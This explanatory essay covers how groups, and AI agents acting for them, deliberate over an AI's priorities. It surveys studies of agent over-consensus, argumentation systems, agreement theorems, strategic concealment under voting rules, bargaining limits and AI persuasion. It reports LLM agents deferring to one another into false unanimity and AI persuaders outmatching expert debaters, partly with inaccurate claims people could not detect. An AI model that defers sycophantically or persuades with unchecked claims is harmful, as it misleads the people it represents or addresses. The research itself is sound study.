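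Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared AI agents with 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent began with one participant's answer from before the discussion. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51.1% ended in full agreement. The rate for agents replaying those groups was 85.2% with a model in its ordinary chat mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode.

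At those rates, agreement among the agents is almost no evidence of agreement among the people. Even if the reasoning agents agreed in every group whose human members did, the people would have agreed in only 53% of the groups where the agents did (51.1 ÷ 95.6), compared with 51% of all groups. For the chat agents, the figure is at most 60%.

Agreement was also a poor sign of a correct answer. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with neutral words, 74% of the reasoning groups agreed on a wrong answer. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) reports that agents who at first disagreed on 1,963 other questions with known answers ended up agreeing unanimously on a wrong answer to 23.9% of them.

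### Shared habits or too much deference

Agents might agree because their models already lean towards the same answer, or because each gives in too easily when another disagrees. Shao tested this by hiding the agents' messages from one another. In chat mode, full agreement fell from 87% to 31%, so most of it depended on the messages. In reasoning mode, it fell only from 100% to 91%, so those agents barely needed a discussion. However, the task was the original version of a famous puzzle, and they may have already known the answer.

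*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) gives further evidence of deference. On questions that began with a two-to-one split, agents that debated reached unanimity 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as the same agents working alone. The debating agents settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the model.

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to value conflicts than studies of puzzles are, because value conflicts may not have right answers. Its data cover 2,788 Americans who discussed topics such as euthanasia in groups of four. The researchers built "digital twins" of participants from their demographic details, initial opinions and reasons. Private opinions converged more in groups of twins based on an untuned Llama model than in the human groups. On a six-point scale, the standard deviation fell by 0.34 among the twins and 0.10 among the humans.

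Like the human participants, the AI twins tended to move towards whoever they were talking to, but the untuned twins moved too far. One participant began by strongly disagreeing that mainstream news organisations do a good job, and still called them very biased in the last round. His untuned twin said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale. After the twins were trained on the human conversations, the standard deviation of their opinions fell by 0.06, slightly less than for people, so training can at least partly correct this fault.

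Another possible remedy is to use different models for different agents. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) argues that agents on a single model are the same reasoner "asked to wear different hats", and that convergence is a failure when the purpose is to map different values. But mixing models may not be enough. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) tried it on 50 questions from international opinion surveys. Mixing models changed what the agents said, but they changed their chosen answer in only about 4% to 5% of turns, whatever the mixture. The agents all worked from the same information, and the study suggests giving them different information instead. This fits Habermolt's results, where a topic interview was associated with more varied opinions and a wider range of models was not.

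Agents don't always agree too much. In a supplementary comparison, Shao found that they converged too little on a subjective task. A particular set of agents should be compared with people on the same kind of question before anyone assumes that the agents agree too much or corrects for it by a fixed amount.

### Reporting disagreement as a result

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for analysing public policies in which the agents don't have to agree. It treats a failure to converge as "a first-class explainable output", meaning a finding to report with its reasons. An LLM proposes the stakeholders and a value system for each based on the policy question, or the user supplies them. The agents put forward proposals and raise objections, and each objection must quote the argument it attacks. An unanswered objection stands. The program then uses a Dung-style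 graph of arguments and attacks to work out which proposals survive, and reports how each position looks under several value systems.

For a policymaker, this approach avoids the main fault of the training loop in *Learning to Negotiate*, because agents can succeed without hiding a conflict. It also preserves more information than Habermolt's single winning statement. If the hospital and the government agency couldn't agree on access to patients' records, a report could show whether they disagreed about privacy or about whether access prevents attacks.

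The result still depends on how well the agents argue. If an LLM overlooks the best reply to an objection, its stakeholder loses the point. Even a system that is free to report disagreement will miss it if its agents concede too easily. A group that the first step leaves out has no agent, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues note that no later step can recover its views. They also warn that the agents carry their models' biases and that nobody should treat the output as a consultation with the population. Their short description gives no figures on how often the agents disagree, or on whether real stakeholders disagree about the same things.

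### An experiment that would tell

None of these studies compares agents with the people they represent on a real conflict of values that the group has to settle. One could do so with, say, 200 households that have to decide how a home assistant should handle recordings and secrets. An agent would interview each member, and each member would privately answer ten specific cases. The researchers would then run every household's agents in several ways before its members had talked:

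- The agents negotiate normally and may report that they can't agree.
- The agents answer the same cases without seeing one another's messages.
- The agents negotiate with interviews from strangers in place of their users' own.
- The agents negotiate again on different underlying models.

Afterwards, the members would discuss the cases themselves without knowing what their agents had decided. Finally, they would see the agents' agreement and say whether they accepted it.

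If the agents agreed almost as often without seeing one another's messages, and the household members' private answers were further apart, the agreement would come mostly from the models' shared habits. If the agents agreed more often than the members did, but only when they could read one another's messages, they would be deferring to one another too much. If they reached the same agreement when given strangers' interviews, they would not be representing anybody. The most important comparison is between households, because agreement among agents is evidence of agreement among people only if it is more common in households whose members also agree, and if the agents settle on the same answers as those members.

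The sample should include many households whose members can't settle the question. By Jarrett and colleagues' standard, those households' agents should usually fail to settle it too.

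## What the theorems require of rationality and good faith

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational and honest people who start from the same assumptions should end up agreeing, at least about facts. A group deciding an AI's priorities has to ask whether the theorem also applies to values, and what happens when people aren't honest.

### Why rational people can't agree to disagree

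Aumann's theorem concerns two people who share a *prior*, meaning they start with the same probabilities for every possible state of the world. They then learn different things and update their estimates of how likely some event is. If these estimates are *common knowledge*, so that each person knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end, then the estimates must be equal.

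John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis showed in 1982 how people can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their estimates. In an adaptation of a standard classroom example, Ruth and Tom's robot broke a vase on one of nine days, each equally likely beforehand. A software fault affected the robot on days 3 and 4, and they want to know how likely it is that the vase broke on one of those days. Ruth checked the vase at the end of days 3, 6 and 9, and Tom checked at the end of days 4, 8 and 9. Each knows when the other checked but not what the other saw. The vase broke on day 1, so Ruth knows only that it broke on one of days 1 to 3, and Tom knows only that it broke on one of days 1 to 4.

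1. Ruth says 1/3, because the fault affected one of her three days.
2. Tom says 1/2, because it affected two of his four.
3. Ruth says 1/3 again. Tom's answer rules out days 5 to 9, but she had already ruled them out.
4. Tom changes his answer to 1/3. If the vase had broken on day 4, Ruth would have started with days 4 to 6, worked out from his first answer that it was day 4, and said 1. Since she didn't, he can rule out day 4.

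They now agree, although neither has said when they found the vase broken. But they haven't found the truth, because the fault wasn't to blame. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question the conditions under which the estimate people agree on is approximately correct.

### How much talk it takes

Scott Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that such conversations needn't be absurdly long. He had suspected that they might be, which would have explained why real people keep disagreeing. For two people to agree within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, on the order of 1/(δε²) messages are enough. Agreeing within 0.1 with 95% probability, for example, takes about 2,000 messages. The number doesn't depend on how much either person knows, and each message can be as short as two bits.

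The proof tracks the square of the latest estimate, averaged over all possible states of the world. Each new estimate takes the previous one into account, so this average never falls. While the probability that the two people's estimates differ by more than ε is at least δ, each message raises the average by at least δε². Because the average can't exceed 1, this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

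Computing the estimates is much harder than sending them. Aaronson gives a method for people or machines with limited computing power, but its running time grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is 8 billion for the same targets. He accepts that the method isn't practical.

Real conversations also don't follow the pattern the theorem predicts. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. Aaronson shows that if they meet the theorem's conditions, Alice should expect Bob's new estimate to be 90% on average. Most people would be pleased if he went up to 15%. But a conversation that seems to bring people no closer to agreement doesn't prove that anyone is irrational. *Rational Dialogues* (2023) shows that any finite exchange of opinions, however odd, could be the start of a dialogue between two perfectly rational people.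 Their opinions are guaranteed to converge only if the dialogue continues forever.

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, extends this line of work to any number of people and AI agents who must agree on several objectives. The agents don't start with a common prior and have to construct one as they talk, so the length of the conversation can depend on the number of possible situations, unlike in Aaronson's result. A later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves that once there are enough agents or enough objectives, the agents can't avoid the overhead of reaching agreement, however rational they are or however much computing power they have.

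Agreeing on many objectives would take a lot of discussion, because a household that agrees on how likely its recordings are to leak must still work out separately how likely the robot is to injure the cat. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) gives bounds in Aaronson's style for several estimates at once, but a group with one evening to talk should still choose a few questions that matter.

### Beliefs and values

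In all these results, the parties are estimating something, but the weight a person gives to safety usually isn't an estimate. When friend 2 says his weight for safety is 0.6, friend 1 learns something about friend 2. If they are both rational and honest, they will end up agreeing that friend 2's weight is 0.6 and friend 1's is 0.2, but they can still disagree about how much safety matters.

Aumann's theorem would cover the weights themselves only if there were a correct weight for safety that both friends were trying to find. Each would have to treat the other's opinion as evidence about that weight, and they would need the same prior about what it is and how reliable people's opinions about it are. Some philosophers think there are moral facts of this kind. Even if they are right, a common prior would be hard to assume, because people who disagree about morality often disagree about whose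 moral judgement to trust.

Aaronson asks why anyone should favour their own prior, when different genes or a different upbringing would have led them to another. This is a good reason to be humble about facts, but it has less force for someone who cares about privacy and doesn't claim to have noticed a fact that others missed.

The theorem is more useful for interpretations, which often depend on facts. The hospital and the government agency, for example, disagree about whether unrestricted access to records would prevent attacks. If they have shared their estimates honestly for a long time and still disagree, they probably started from different priors or at least one of them isn't updating properly. A mediator could then ask what each assumed before seeing any evidence.

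### When it pays to hide an argument

Honesty is the assumption a group has most reason to doubt. *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) studies people who each hold some arguments and choose which ones to disclose. A program then uses one of Dung's definitions to work out which arguments survive. This definition is more cautious than a preferred extension, because when two arguments only attack each other, it accepts neither. Each person wants as many of their own arguments as possible to survive.

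Here is their example with invented content, about a home assistant:

| | Argument | Who has it | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The last update switched off encryption | Manufacturer | B |
| B | Encryption makes stolen recordings unreadable | Security consultant | C |
| C | Thieves could listen to the recordings | Household | D, E |
| D | The assistant should record conversations to improve its answers | Manufacturer | – |
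| E | Support staff should be able to replay them to fix faults | Manufacturer | – |

If everyone discloses everything, A defeats B, so C survives and defeats D and E. The manufacturer's only surviving argument is A. If the manufacturer keeps quiet about the update, B defeats C, and both D and E survive. The household then agrees to the recordings because it doesn't know they are unencrypted.

Rahwan and Larson prove that nobody gains by hiding arguments if no participant's own arguments attack one another, either directly or indirectly through a chain of other people's arguments. In the example, A attacks D indirectly, through B and C. The proof works because a new argument can only defeat arguments it attacks directly or indirectly. Someone whose own arguments don't attack one another in either way therefore loses nothing by disclosing one more of them.

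Rahwan and Larson overstate their result when they also say that the condition is necessary. Suppose someone has only two arguments, one of which attacks the other, and nobody else has any. Exactly one argument survives whether or not they hide the attacker, so hiding it gains them nothing. Their proof shows only that hiding an argument helps in some cases that break the condition.

Still, the condition is demanding, because it fails for people who know facts that count against their own side, and they are often the people who know most about the system. The result also assumes that a verifier catches anyone who invents an argument and removes them from the process. A household has no obvious equivalent to a court's power to punish perjury. A follow-up paper, *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics* (Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, 2009), covers people who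 care about particular arguments rather than how many survive, and people who lie rather than just keep quiet.

### Honesty when everyone has a veto

*Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) shows that giving every member a veto can give people a reason to misreport what they know, even though it seems a good way to protect minorities and encourage serious discussion.

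Their example is a jury, but the same setup applies equally well to a three-person hospital committee deciding whether to let an AI system read patients' records. Each member has privately tested the system and got a good or a bad result. Cautious members want to approve it only if all three results are good, while keen members want to approve it if at least one is. The members announce their results and then vote.

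If approval has to be unanimous, a keen member with a bad result has reason to lie. Her announcement matters only when the other two results are good and at least one of the other members is cautious. In that case, an honest announcement would lead to a veto, but if she claims a good result, the committee approves the system, which is what she wants. The lie carries no risk, because she can veto the system herself if the other results turn out to be bad.

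Under majority rule, the same lie can backfire. If both of the others are keen and have bad results, her false report will persuade them to approve a system that all three would have rejected, and she can't stop them with only one vote. Suppose each of the others is equally likely to be cautious or keen, and each test is right 80% of the time. She then estimates that lying has a 4% chance of getting her the result she wants and a 13% chance of getting her one she doesn't want, so she tells the truth. If each is 60% likely to be cautious and the tests are right only 70% of the time, the chances are 7.6% and 5.9%, so she lies.

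Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that under unanimity, members can all be relied on to share what they know only if they all know that they would always agree once they had all the evidence. If honesty is possible under unanimity, it is possible under any other voting rule, but the reverse isn't true. Austen-Smith and Feddersen assume that everyone agrees on which option a piece of evidence supports. People with different values often don't, which would make honest sharing even harder.

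Members in this model can't prove what they saw. If they could show the others their test data, unanimity could do better than majority rule instead of worse. The committee should therefore ask for the data before it considers the voting rule.

Majority rule doesn't guarantee honesty either. Meirowitz (2007), in *In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation*, finds that people with different values will speak truthfully before a vote only if those on every side are optimistic that the majority shares their preferences. The belief is enough, even though they can't all be right. In a large electorate, even this may not help. Odora, in *Deliberation and Voting*, considers voters who agree about some questions and disagree ideologically about others, and concludes that if the electorate is large enough, somebody would always gain by misleading the others, so truthful communication is never an equilibrium,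 whatever the voting rule.

A group setting an AI's priorities may therefore have to choose between two kinds of good faith. A veto makes it more likely that everyone consents to the result, but it can make people less candid about the facts it depends on.

### Worthwhile deals that fail

Bargainers also have secrets, mainly about how much they would give up. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that these secrets can prevent deals that would benefit both sides, whatever procedure the bargainers use.

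Suppose Ruth wants the robot to stop recording in the living room, and offers to take over some of Tom's housework in return. The change is worth between 0 and 10 hours of housework to her, and Tom would need between 0 and 10 hours of help to make up for it. Every value in that range is equally likely, and Ruth and Tom each know only their own. Ruth writes down how many hours she offers, and Tom writes down how many he demands. If her offer is at least as high as his demand, they make the deal, and she does the number of hours halfway between the two.

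Ruth has a reason to offer less than the change is worth to her, and Tom has a reason to demand more than he would lose by it. Suppose Ruth's gain is worth 6 hours and Tom's loss is worth 4.5. If both shade their numbers as much as is in their interest, Ruth offers 4.8 hours and Tom demands 5.5, so they don't reach a deal, even though 5 hours would have suited them both. With this procedure, they reach a deal only if Ruth's gain exceeds Tom's loss by at least 2.5 hours. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so only about 16% of the possible benefit is lost.

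No other voluntary procedure would do better on average in this example. To keep Ruth and Tom honest while securing every worthwhile deal, a procedure has to leave each of them, on average, as well off as if they alone received the deal's entire benefit. But there is only one benefit to share, so someone outside would have to make up the difference.

The theorem assumes that the parties are selfish, that one person's figure reveals nothing about the other's, and that they can't be sure in advance whether a worthwhile deal exists. It may not apply to a couple who know each other well. If Ruth's gain is certainly above 6 hours and Tom's loss is certainly below 5, they can agree on 5.5. The theorem also assumes that Ruth can compensate Tom in something they both value, which is impossible if he regards the recordings as a matter of principle.

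When talks about an AI's rules break down, the parties may therefore have missed a compromise both would have accepted. Calculating the Nash solution wouldn't fix this, because someone first has to find out the parties' true scores.

### Persuaders who outmatch everyone else

An argument can also be unfair when nobody hides anything, because some participants are much more persuasive than others. AI has made this problem worse. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

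In the first three experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included the top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people, debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers. The debaters chose the policies, were paid to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them later returned after two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. The table gives the effects in points, compared with the control group:

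| Persuaders | Effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence on average, and conversations with an AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

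The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplied. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost at once, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people mostly could not tell when their partner was making things up.

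Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a household may write its opinions into a machine's rules on the day of the discussion, and those rules will remain after the effect on opinions has faded.

These conversations were between strangers and had only one persuader, so they don't show what would happen if an opponent could reply or people already trusted the person arguing with them. Opponents who can reply may still be unable to keep up. In a system like KITA AI, where an unanswered objection stands, a participant with an AI could win just by raising more objections than the others have time to answer. If everyone uses AI, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence could shift to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. A manufacturer that supplies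 both a household's home assistant and its AI adviser would have influence over both sides of the argument.

### What the remedies cost

Limiting the length and frequency of messages is the remedy with the most direct evidence, since it removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters. But it also removes information. If an AI has 37 accurate and relevant points about the safety of a medical system, the committee would want to hear them. Participants could instead submit long documents in advance, with time for everybody to check them, but this slows the process.

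Private final ballots, like the questionnaires in a Deliberative Poll, protect people who are afraid to contradict a parent or an employer, although members of a three-person household can often guess who voted which way. Private ballots also make it easier to argue for one thing and vote for another, and they leave no record of why the group decided as it did. They don't stop anyone from lying earlier in the discussion either. In the political economist Peter Coughlan's model of a jury that takes a private straw poll before the real vote, jurors still had reasons to misreport their evidence when their biases differed and were known.

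The group can also choose a procedure that rewards honesty. The median rule in sequential deliberation does this for positions on a line, unlike the weighted averages that reward people for overstating their weights. Rahwan and Larson's procedure does it if each person's arguments don't undermine one another. But the group can use such a rule only for questions that fit its assumptions. In Ruth and Tom's case, an outsider could make honesty worthwhile by adding an average of about 1.7 hours of housework per negotiation, perhaps by hiring a cleaner. That would give them a new reason to lie, because they could get more cleaning by both overstating the deal's value.

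Disclosing interests helps people judge what they hear, for example when the person recommending a home assistant works for its manufacturer. But Coughlan found that when people know one another's biases and those biases differ, no voting rule can guarantee an honest discussion. Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude that making people declare their biases before they speak conflicts with getting them to share everything they know. In the hospital committee, a keen member who knows that both of the others are cautious no longer has to worry that her lie will backfire.

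This drawback is small if everyone can already guess the interest, as with the manufacturer, or if speakers can prove their claims. For other participants, the order of the discussion may matter more than whether they disclose their interests. Members could share their evidence before saying what they want the machine to do, though in a family everyone may already know what the others want.
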